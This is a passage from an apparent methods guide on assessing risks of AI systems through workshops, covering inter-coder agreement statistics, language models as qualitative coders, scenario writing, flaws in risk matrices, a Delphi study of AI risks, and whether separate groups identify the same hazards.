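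The coders ended with four themes, one of which is that remote touch complicates consent and exposes users to physical harassment. This theme combines two problems. Some participants feared that bullies would send unwanted touches to colleagues. Others pointed out that friends pat each other on the back without asking, and that someone who does this from a distance can't see whether it is welcome. If the coders had used only the label "harassment", they would have lost the second problem, which can occur even when no one means harm.

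The team also had to decide which notes were in scope. Some participants imagined machines that move a person's body, which goes beyond touch in the strict sense. The researchers kept these notes because touch was still central to the ideas and the participants thought they mattered. The school's coders should settle such questions in advance, for example whether a note about phones in general counts as a note about the chatbot.

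The coders had helped run the workshops whose notes they coded, which has much the same advantages and risks as sitting on one's own panel. Wu and colleagues report no agreement score, so readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed before they met. Wu and colleagues also mention that some handwritten notes were hard to read later, which is a good reason to type up notes before the people who wrote them leave.

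### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Inter-coder agreement is how often two people assign the same codes when they code the same notes separately. For example, two coders might separately decide whether the code "unwanted reader" applies to each of 60 notes.

| | Second coder applies it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder applies it | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 30 | 35 |
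| Total | 23 | 37 | 60 |

They agree on 18 + 30 = 48 notes, so the observed agreement is 48/60 = 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. If each coder had applied the code just as often but at random, both would have applied it to (25/60) × (23/60) = 0.16 of the notes, and neither would have applied it to (35/60) × (37/60) = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

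κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a score from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". But McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions "clearly arbitrary".

The twelve disagreements are more useful than the label. For example, the first coder's seven extra notes might all be about the vendor's support staff, whom the codebook doesn't mention. The coders can then improve the definition and try again with new notes. The Virginia Tech teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains that a score is meaningful only if the coders worked separately and had not yet discussed the notes being scored. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* also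 advises recording every change to the codebook.

Kappa tends to be low for rare codes. Suppose the coders again disagree on 12 notes, 7 one way and 5 the other, but both apply the code to only 3 notes and neither applies it to 45. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.74, so kappa falls to 0.22. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, which compares how a language model and human experts scored interviews with maths teachers. On one theme the model matched the experts in 93% of interviews, yet kappa was only 0.20. The paper also reports 0.97 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is less distorted when a code is very rare or very common. However, 0.97 is higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for a chance-corrected score unless it gives partial credit for near misses, and the paper doesn't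 mention doing that. It is safest to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they like.

Many of the most serious harms in a workshop will be rare codes, so a low kappa for one of them is not a reason to delete it. A high kappa is not always a good sign either, because coders agree more easily on broad codes. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional support in dialogue, merging ten codes into three raised the average kappa between sets of AI-generated labels from 0.631 to 0.716. A team could raise its kappa the same way by merging "parent reads chats" and "classmate posts chats" into "privacy problem", but the district would then learn much less about what to fix.

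Kappa works for exactly two coders and for categories with no order. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha when there are more coders, when the categories have an order (such as "no threat", "some threat" and "clear threat" to a value) or when some coders skipped some notes. Its formula starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

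Alpha for the 60 notes in the table is 0.59, almost the same as kappa. Alpha would be a better choice than kappa if three people shared the district's two hundred notes and two of them coded each note. McDonald and colleagues quote Krippendorff's guideline of requiring at least 0.80 and accepting 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. If a note can carry several codes, the coders should calculate a score for each code, because an average can hide a code that nobody understands.

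### The dispute over agreement scores

Most researchers in this area don't report an agreement score. McDonald and colleagues sampled papers from 2016 to 2018 at two leading conferences on how people use computers. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 32 gave an agreement score. Among the 29 that used workshops, design sessions or similar exercises, 4 did.

McDonald and colleagues think an agreement score is worth calculating when coders divide the data between them, apply codes fixed in advance, or base findings on how often a code occurs, or when other teams may reuse the codebook. They see little point in a score when the coding is obvious, or when codes are only a step towards a theme and the differences between coders are informative. They add that pressure to agree can do harm, because it may exclude the interpretation of a coder from a marginalised group. In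 their own study, they calculated a kappa of 0.85 for deciding which papers counted as qualitative, which needed judgement, but calculated none for recording whether a paper mentioned an agreement score, since that needed no judgement.

Braun and Clarke have a more basic objection to agreement scores. They accept that some researchers use a fixed codebook and measure agreement, and they want that work judged by its own standards. In their own approach, reflexive thematic analysis, coders use their knowledge and background to interpret the data. Scoring agreement means assuming that a note has a correct code for both coders to find. Braun and Clarke reject the idea that themes are "diamonds scattered in the sand", so they consider demonstrating reliability in this kind of work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". In an interview, *A starting point for your journey, not a map*,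 they complain about authors who say they followed Braun and Clarke but report codebooks, consensus coding and agreement scores, when Braun says she and Clarke "advocate for the opposite".

Whether a risk workshop should measure agreement between coders depends on what they are coding. Deciding whether note 4 involves a classmate takes little interpretation, and if two coders often disagree about such things, their codebook is faulty. If the district wants to tell the vendor that 31 notes concern unwanted readers, it also needs to know that another coder would have counted about 31. Agreement on stakeholders, uses and harms is therefore worth measuring. Coding values is closer to the interpretive work Braun and Clarke have in mind. When one coder writes "privacy" on note 1 and the other writes "autonomy", the district learns more from seeing both coders' reasons than from a kappa or a compromise.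 But a team that doesn't measure agreement should still let readers trace each theme back to its notes, so they don't have to take the interpretation on trust.

### Why the biggest theme may not be the biggest risk

The number of notes about a harm doesn't show how serious it is. Suppose fourteen notes on the wall are about cheating and only note 1 is about a boy whose parents learn that he may be gay. Cheating could have more notes because teachers deal with it every week, so it comes to mind quickly, and the district's panel has three teachers but only one counsellor. One fast writer may also have produced six of the fourteen.

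The coders' own choices also affect the totals, without changing how likely any pupil is to come to harm. If they split notes freely, some themes grow. If they combine privacy with dignity, as the Washington team did, the combined group will look bigger than either would alone.

Counting the participants who raise a concern, instead of the notes that mention it, helps a little. But if nine out of ten participants mention cheating, that shows only that the concern is common among them. The count doesn't measure how many pupils the harm would affect, how badly, or whether anyone could undo it. McDonald and colleagues note that themes need not match the most frequent codes, and Braun and Clarke criticize reporting how often each theme occurs.

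Counts are more useful for finding gaps. If no note mentions parents who don't speak English, the organisers know whom to ask next.

### Language models as coders

Coding two hundred notes twice takes people a day or two, while a language model can do it in minutes. In tests so far, models have done better at applying a codebook that people wrote than at inventing their own codes.

Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 repeat the manual coding of physics education transcripts. After the researchers tuned the prompts, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), one researcher and three newer models each coded the study's material independently. Once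 the codes had clearer definitions, alpha between the researcher and each model ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.80 for GPT 5.2.

In the largest test, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), 46 models coded 150 invented statements by refugees about needs that aid had not met. Several models were about as reliable as experienced people. The models differed more in how well they recognised needs that a speaker only hinted at or that fell outside the set codes, which is the kind of difficulty note 10 would pose. The results call for some caution because a language model had helped write the statements, and the study comes from KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding in its own software.

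How well a model codes depends a good deal on its instructions. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 60 interviews. With a first-draft prompt, kappa was 0.43, and it fell to 0.36 when they asked the model to reason step by step. With a prompt they had refined against human coding, kappa was 0.49, and it rose to 0.60 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The refined prompt had scored 0.74 on the five interviews they used to choose it, so a team that checks a model only on its practice notes will probably overestimate how well it codes.

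Models also agree with one another more than they agree with people, at least in some studies. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), three leading models coded software developers' survey answers, and alpha among them averaged 0.94. Alpha measures only their agreement, so they could still have been wrong. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two AI coders both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Agreement between them was above 0.85 on every dataset, but their F1 score against the datasets' existing labels averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and 1 is perfect. Two copies of one model presumably make many of the same mistakes. Accuracy was lower still, at 0.60, on cases where the two disagreed or couldn't decide, so a person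 could sensibly check those first.

Results are weaker when language models generate the codes themselves. Marston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jennings and colleagues in which GPT-4o achieved an average kappa of 0.71 when applying a human codebook. When GPT-4 generated its own codes for the study, only 31% matched the human ones. The researchers judged another 26% to be reasonable alternatives and 42% unreasonable.

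In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 903 answers from doctoral students. Because the model and the people worded their codes differently, the researchers compared how each had grouped the answers. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two coders put the same pairs of answers together or keep them apart, with 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical grouping. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but for codes it ranged from 0.35 on one survey question to 0.85 on another. The researchers consider this close to human consistency, which they put at 0.68, but that figure measures how well each person's codes matched the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study did not measure how well two people would agree.

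The models' themes also tend to be broad. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model produced fewer, much larger themes than the human analyst. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which models tended to overgeneralise and did better on surface themes than on culturally embedded ones. For the school, a model might group the boy's parents, the supply teacher and the classmate with the password under a single theme called "privacy concerns".

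None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. For now, the district could have two people write the codebook and code the notes, then have a model code the same notes with the finished codebook, and reread every note it codes differently. The pupils' notes need more care. Marston and colleagues suggest that organisations with sensitive data run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. If the district can't do that, only people should code the pupils' notes.

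## Turning themes into scenarios and ranked lists

Suppose the coders report that pupils can't tell who will read what they confide. The official who has to sign the contract may agree and still not know what to change, because the theme covers a guessed password, a supply teacher with too much access and an automatic email to parents. The bare label "privacy" is even less useful. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a workshop report from a research centre at Northwestern University, describes abstractions such as fairness and transparency as "nearly impossible to operationalize". Vague labels also make risks harder to rank. Talbot (2020) points out on his blog that nobody can calculate a likelihood for a one-word risk such as "Terrorism".

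### From a theme to a specific case

A usable scenario has six parts, shown here for the note about the boy and the weekly summary.

| Part | In this scenario |
|---|---|
| System | The homework chatbot, which emails parents a weekly summary unless someone turns this off |
| Actor | The vendor's product manager, who chose that default, and the school's IT administrator, who never checked it |
| Intent | To keep parents informed; neither of them meant any harm |
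| Chain of events | A thirteen-year-old asks the chatbot if he is gay. The summary mentions "questions about sexuality". His father reads it and confronts him |
| Person harmed | The boy, who no longer feels safe at home |
| Value at stake | Privacy, and his autonomy to decide whom to tell and when |

The chain of events is the most useful part for the district, because someone could intervene at each link. The school could turn the summaries off, the vendor could limit them to the school subjects a pupil has worked on, or the login screen could show a warning that parents get an email. If the writers can't explain how one link leads to the next, the story probably has a gap or the harm is less plausible than it sounded.

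At the CASMI workshop, people from medicine, journalism and law wrote scenarios with technologists. Each story had a setting and characters with motives, as in Kieslich and colleagues' chatbot study, and a sequence of actions that affected the writer's own field. In one, a clinic uses software to diagnose skin problems. The software classifies every spot as benign because its developers trained it on pictures from a different kind of imaging machine. An exhausted doctor with a full waiting room accepts the result, and months later a dermatologist finds cancer. A list of technical faults would have included the training data, but probably not the doctor's workload.

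Details like these make a story more convincing, but each one makes it less likely. The boy's father is less likely to find out from a summary and confront him that evening than to find out at all. A panel ranking the scenarios should therefore score the general case (a parent learns from a summary something the pupil wanted to keep private) and treat the story as an illustration.

### Five scenarios about generative AI

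Cheong and colleagues turned the themes from the Washington workshop into five scenarios, all about imaginary products:

- FancyEdu is an excellent AI tutor that only a couple of school districts in Washington State can afford. By 2030, the gap between these districts and the rest in college admissions and later income has more than tripled. Students from poorer districts sue the state.
- SecretEdu is a free AI tutor that teaches well but encourages distrust of LGBTQIA+ people. Some of its users attack people at a parade.
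- Argumenta is a writing and translation tool that online communities can adjust using their own past posts. Some communities end up with extremist versions, and the people they target suffer more insults and have private information published.
- MemoryMate imitates a user's former partner. Riley becomes obsessed with a replica of Alex, withdraws from real relationships and ends up in hospital after self-harm. The company refuses the family's request to close the account.
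- MemoryMate+ adds sexual acts with the replica. Alex learns from Riley's family what Riley has been doing with it.

The team wanted each scenario to show benefits as well as harms. The set of scenarios had to cover both tangible harms, such as injury, and intangible ones, such as reduced self-control. It also had to include both malicious AI companies and companies that caused harm by accident.

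Varying the cases on purpose is a good way to keep a set of scenarios from being all about hackers. But five stories can't cover every combination, and none of these has a clearly well-meaning company whose product puts someone in physical danger. The stories also differ in so many ways that a reader can't tell which difference changes the legal result. Matched pairs would make that easier to see. For example, one version of SecretEdu could have a company that wants to spread prejudice, and another could have a company that never noticed the prejudice in its training data.

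The paper is also inconsistent about which values the stories threaten. The caption of its summary table links SecretEdu to autonomy, but the table links it to diversity and well-being. For Argumenta, the caption lists diversity and the table lists privacy and mental well-being. For MemoryMate, the caption lists privacy and the table lists autonomy and well-being. All of these links are defensible, which is a good reason to write down each story's chain of events before arguing about which value it threatens.

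### Testing the scenarios against US law

For each scenario, the team identified the parties and the legal issues. They read reference works and law review articles first, then the Constitution, federal and state laws, and court decisions, and asked which claims would be effective. Three outside lawyers commented on the analysis.

The team also assumed that the companies could not rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Courts had not settled whether the law covers AI-generated text. If it does, many of the claims below would be harder to win.

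The authors judged whether the AI company could be held accountable under each of seven areas of law. Of their 35 answers, 26 were "unlikely", nine were "maybe" and none was "likely".

| Scenario | Physical danger | Company's intent | Areas of law rated "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FancyEdu | No | Good | None |
| SecretEdu | Yes | Bad | Product liability |
| Argumenta | No | Good | Defamation, privacy |
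| MemoryMate | Yes | Unclear | Product liability, privacy, emotional distress |
| MemoryMate+ | No | Bad | Privacy, emotional distress, deepfakes |

Constitutional and civil rights law fail in all five cases. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, not private companies. FancyEdu's students do sue a government, but the Supreme Court has held that education is not a fundamental right and that unequal school funding can be lawful. Civil rights laws reach some private businesses, but the authors doubt that an app like SecretEdu counts as a public accommodation or a publicly funded school programme.

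The other claims depend on details. Defamation law protects specific people, so it might help Argumenta's targets but not LGBTQIA+ people in general. Product liability requires a physical injury, and SecretEdu's victims would also have to prove that the app's bias caused the attack, rather than the attackers' own choices. Alex's privacy claims depend on whether Alex lives in a state with a suitable law, such as California or Illinois. The table lists Alex's emotional distress claim as a "maybe", but the text describes it as "likely to be effective".

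A company's bad intent seems to matter less than one might expect. SecretEdu's maker has bad intent and its users hurt people, but only one area of law might help against it. Two might help against Argumenta, whose maker means well. Claims do better when the harm falls on an identifiable person, especially one whose data the company used, than when it falls on a whole group. Five stories can only suggest this pattern, but it fits the authors' concern that US law deals badly with diffuse harms.

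The total of 26 "unlikely" answers overstates the case against the law. Nobody would sue FancyEdu's maker under a deepfake law, so that answer isn't evidence of a gap. The team also chose the stories with the law in mind, settling on the final versions after Cheong presented preliminary legal research on the candidates, including possible outcomes. In the extended abstract, Cheong and colleagues say they looked for cases with "salient and challenging legal questions". Hard cases can show where the law might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

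The legal research also dates from 2023, with the extended abstract covering sources up to May and the last outside comments arriving in September. US courts and legislators may have changed the answers in the three years since, so anyone who wants to rely on the table would need to repeat the research. The stories can still be used as test cases.

The school district can make the same kind of table without hiring a legal team. The rows would list its own scenarios, and the columns would list safeguards such as the contract, account settings, staff training and the law. For each scenario, the district would judge whether each safeguard is likely to prevent the harm. If none is, it should raise the scenario with the vendor.

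### Scoring likelihood and severity

With thirty scenarios and time to deal with six, the district has to rank them. The usual method is to score each scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores. A risk matrix shows the results as a coloured grid, with red for the worst combinations.

Risk matrices are popular, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. The main problem is that the scores only give an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

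An example with money makes the error easy to see. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a severity scale on which a loss of $10,000 to $1 million scores 2 and a loss of $1 million to $100 million scores 3. Suppose the district combines it with a likelihood scale that rises one point for every 20 percentage points, from 1 for anything up to 20% to 5 for anything above 80%.

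| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Product of scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is down for a week | 90% (score 5) | $20,000 (score 2) | 10 | $18,000 |
| Someone steals and publishes every chat | 5% (score 1) | $20 million (score 3) | 3 | $1,000,000 |

The outage scores much higher than the theft, although the theft's expected loss, its probability multiplied by its cost, is more than fifty times as large. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls this kind of error risk inversion and includes it among 24 problems with the method. Another is range compression, in which very different risks get the same score. Here, a loss of $2 million and a loss of $90 million would both score 3. Inversion is a particular danger when the common harms are mild and the grave ones are rare, as is often true of the harms that workshop participants list.

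If each step on a scale multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, there is a correct way to combine the scores, but it uses addition. Suppose each likelihood step means ten times the chance and each severity step a hundred times the loss. Then:

log₁₀(expected loss) = likelihood score + 2 × severity score + a constant

Severity counts double because each step on its scale is a hundredfold increase, which equals two tenfold steps. Few panels define their scales this carefully, and no formula can correct the scores if the steps are uneven.

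Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is good advice for outages and thefts, but it is harder to follow for harms to values. Nobody has a sound dollar estimate of the harm to a boy whose father reads his secret, and an invented figure would only look precise. Experts may not agree even on a rough score, as raters in the Farsight study disagreed when scoring harms for likelihood and severity.

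For a values workshop, it seems better to judge likelihood and severity separately. Panellists can give likelihood as a percentage range over a stated period, such as "5% to 15% in two years". For severity, they can write down how many people would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The district can then list rare but irreversible harms separately, so that they aren't overlooked among many minor ones.

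### How a Delphi study works

When panellists score aloud, they tend to move their scores towards the first one stated confidently. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting judgements privately over several rounds. Each participant answers and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and participants may revise their answers. The organisers usually repeat this once or twice.

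Suppose nine of the district's panellists estimate a 2% chance that a pupil will get into trouble at home because of a summary, and the counsellor estimates 40%. The counsellor might back down in a meeting, but in a Delphi study the others read an anonymous comment explaining that several pupils a year already get into such trouble over messages on their phones. Some may raise their estimates, while others may reply that the summaries list only school subjects, in which case the counsellor had misunderstood the question.

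The method therefore helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. But people may also move towards the middle simply because they can see where it is, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. Organisers should publish the first-round answers too.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study of AI risks in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some were invited and others volunteered. In Rounds 2 and 3, participants could see how others had answered and read their comments, sometimes below an AI-written summary.

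Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations"). They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries and seven groups, such as users and developers, were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

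The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
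| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It was at least 5% for all 24. The experts generally considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and they considered developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators the most responsible.

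The order of the top five means very little, since their averages differ by only 0.05. Averaging severity levels has the same weakness as multiplying them. An expert who is certain of a level 3 harm and one who sees an even chance of level 1 or level 5 both produce an average of 3, but only the second sees a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were ranked by estimated chance of catastrophe, false information would drop out of the top five, and AI systems that pursue their own goals would rank above it, at about 17%.

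MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the study, lists the figure of 18 risks first among its findings. The paper is more careful, describing 10% as a convenient reference level and warning that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. It also warns against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the experts did not estimate that chance and catastrophes are probably correlated.

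There are good reasons to doubt the percentages. The panellists know about AI risks but have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. "Catastrophic" is defined very broadly, and a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it, and the choice could change an answer a great deal.

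### How far the experts agreed

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. On severity, the experts mostly agreed that "substantial" harm was likely but differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without precedent, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

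Each expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose it. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by average severity, so a district worried about a boy who talks to a chatbot every night would give that risk a different priority depending on which list it used.

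For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% (according to the paper) or 50% (according to its supplement) were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap probably comes from the rule. "Extremely vulnerable" is the top of the five-point scale, so it can only be the median if at least half the experts chose it, whereas "moderately vulnerable" is in the middle and can be the median even if few of them did.

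Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as which groups an AI system harms, and better data could resolve them. Others are about values, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers do with it. More rounds may clarify value disagreements but can't settle them.

### What a Delphi study adds to a workshop

A Delphi study can involve hundreds of people who could never meet, and it gives a quiet specialist the same chance to be heard as a famous professor. Unlike a wall of sticky notes, it also records how much people disagree and why.

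But Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a list of 24 risks to rank, taken from an existing classification, the AI Risk Repository. Peter Slattery, a member of the Delphi team, and his colleagues had built the repository by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, so the list left out any harm that all those frameworks had missed. The experts also struggled to rate one risk that was on the list, the welfare of AI systems, because the severity scale covered only harm to people, property and the environment. The researchers left that risk out of the main charts.

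The categories are also too broad for a particular decision. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot. The school district can't use the rank of "loss of privacy" on a list like this to decide whether to turn off the weekly summary, so it needs a ranking of its own scenarios.

The district could get one by email in the two weeks after its workshop. The organisers would write about a dozen scenarios and ask each panellist for a likelihood range, a description of the severity and a reason for each. The first round should include blank lines where panellists can add missing scenarios. The pupils should judge severity too, in their own sessions, because they know better than the adults how bad it would be if a classmate read their chats. In the second round, everyone would see the full range of answers and could revise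 their own. If the counsellor still says 40% and everyone else says 2%, the official should receive both figures and the counsellor's reason, rather than an average of about 6%, which nobody on the panel believes.

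## Whether a second group would find the same risks

Before acting on the district's ranked scenarios, the official might ask whether ten other people would have come up with the same ones. If not, the list may depend as much on who attended the workshop as on the chatbot. Safety engineers call this repeatability. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines it as whether different analysts reach the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. The direct test is to have several analysts work independently and compare their lists. The paper leaves that test to others, but argues that its modelling steps and minimum set of checks should make results more repeatable. The argument is reasonable, but testing it requires a second group of analysts.

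### Participants, facilitators and coders

Two workshops on the same system can produce different lists of risks for three reasons. Participants may know and worry about different things. Facilitators may word a prompt differently, cut the silent writing short or let one person talk for too long. Coders may split, merge and name the notes differently. Organisers need to know which of these matters most, because differences between participants call for more groups, differences in facilitation for a stricter script, and differences in coding for a better codebook. They can find out by changing only the participants, only the facilitators or only the coders, and comparing the lists.

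| What changes | What stays the same | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Script, facilitator and coders | Recruit two panels in the same way |
| Facilitation | Script, recruitment and coders | Assign panels to two facilitators at random |
| Coding | The notes | Have two teams of coders work separately on the same notes |

Suppose the district runs four panels, two under each facilitator, and has two teams of coders turn all the notes into lists of risks. To compare two lists, it divides the number of risks on both lists by the number on either. Usability researchers call this any-two agreement. If the coding teams agree on 70% of the risks even though they read the same notes, coding alone causes a good deal of disagreement. If panels under the same facilitator agree on 30% and panels under different facilitators on 25%, the participants probably matter much more than the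 facilitator. With four panels, though, a gap of five points could easily be luck. Luck also explains some of the disagreement between panels, since the same ten people would write different notes on another afternoon.

Few districts will pay for four panels. A cheaper check uses the numbers that identify who wrote each note. The coders divide the ten participants at random into two groups of five and compare the notes each group wrote in silence, before anyone read the wall. They repeat this with other random splits and average the results. Both groups have the same facilitator and coders, so any differences come from the participants and from luck. Five people name fewer risks than ten, so two full panels would probably agree somewhat more than the two groups of five do.

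Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats an AI risk workshop with independent groups and reports how many risks they share, or at least none is easy to find. The Washington workshop was one session with one group. Its notes are public, so another team could code them again with little effort. Repeating the session would be harder because new panelists would have lived with chatbots for more than three years and would not be imagining the same technology as the 2023 panel.

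The closest AI case is the set of chatbot-companion workshops where practitioners identified the 244 risks that Zhou and colleagues report. In the main text of their paper, they don't give the number of risks that came up in more than one workshop. In their later exercise, 11 teams used a Futures Wheel, and the reported total of 204 risks is almost exactly the sum of the teams' separate totals, so a risk that five teams named was probably counted five times. In both cases, the researchers could measure the overlap from notes they already have. Until someone does, the best evidence comes from other fields.

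### Different people using the same method

Hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores each failure. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams from the same London hospital trust analyse the same process, the use of two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing if the dose is wrong. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one nurse and one pharmacist. Each met four times for 90 minutes, with the same two facilitators, ground rules, and start and end points for the process. Because facilitation was nearly the same, most differences between the teams' results should come from the participants and from luck.

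| | Team A | Team B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Five highest-scoring failures | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Shebl reports the overlap in failures as 17%, which is 17 out of the 100 that the teams listed, but that total counts every shared failure twice. The teams listed 83 different failures, so their any-two agreement was 20%, and each team had found about a third of the other's list. Even these figures depended on some generous matching, because where the lists differed in detail, Shebl sometimes matched one failure on one list with two or three on the other.

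The teams agreed more closely on the outline of the process. Both described prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs in much the same way. Who was on each team may explain some of the remaining differences. Team A, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, while Team B, which had four pharmacists, included two pharmacy reviews.

The scores differed even more than the lists did. Each team scored a failure by multiplying three ratings out of ten, for severity, probability and how hard the failure was to detect. Team A's scores added up to 3,589 and Team B's to 11,585. If the hospital had acted on every failure scoring at least 168, Team A's highest score, it would have dealt with three failures from Team A's list and 34 from Team B's.

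Two values workshops would probably agree less on specific harms than the hospital teams did. The hospital staff were analysing a process they saw every week, with written guidelines, whereas a panel on a new chatbot has to imagine how people will use it. But two panels could easily agree on broad values, just as the hospital teams agreed on the main stages. A second Washington panel would very likely have raised privacy and fairness too. That agreement would give the district little reassurance, because a panel that lists "privacy" may still overlook the weekly summary to parents.

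Agreement also doesn't show how many risks both groups missed. To measure that, researchers need a list of the risks there were to find, and computer security has something close to one. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked teams of master's students to analyze an online newspaper system using STRIDE, which comes with a catalogue of specific threats under six headings. Two of the researchers worked out which of these threats applied to the system, then checked each team's report for threats that were correct, wrong or missing.

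Ten teams, with a total of 41 students, took part over the first two years. On average, a team correctly identified 21 threats, reported 5 that were wrong and missed 39. Average precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 81%, but average recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, was only 36%. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their average precision was 76% and their average recall was 31%.

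Teams varied widely around the averages. One team found 8 threats, while another found 53 and missed only two. The second team also made the most mistakes, listing 15 incorrect threats. Teams that spent longer on the task did not reliably find more. The two experts disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed. When a catalogue defines what counts as a threat, far more of the variation comes from searching for threats than from checking them.

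This study did not strictly test repeatability, because the teams chose different parts of the system to analyse and the researchers did not measure how far the teams' lists overlapped. The participants were students, and a threat could count as missed only if it was in the catalogue. A values workshop has no such catalogue, so its organisers can't apply the 36% figure to it. Still, these teams had a checklist in front of them and overlooked most of what was on it, so a panel without one has little reason to think its list is complete. The district should not rely on the panel's own impression either, because Scandariato and colleagues found that the students seemed largely unaware of how many threats they had missed.

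### Different readers of the same evidence

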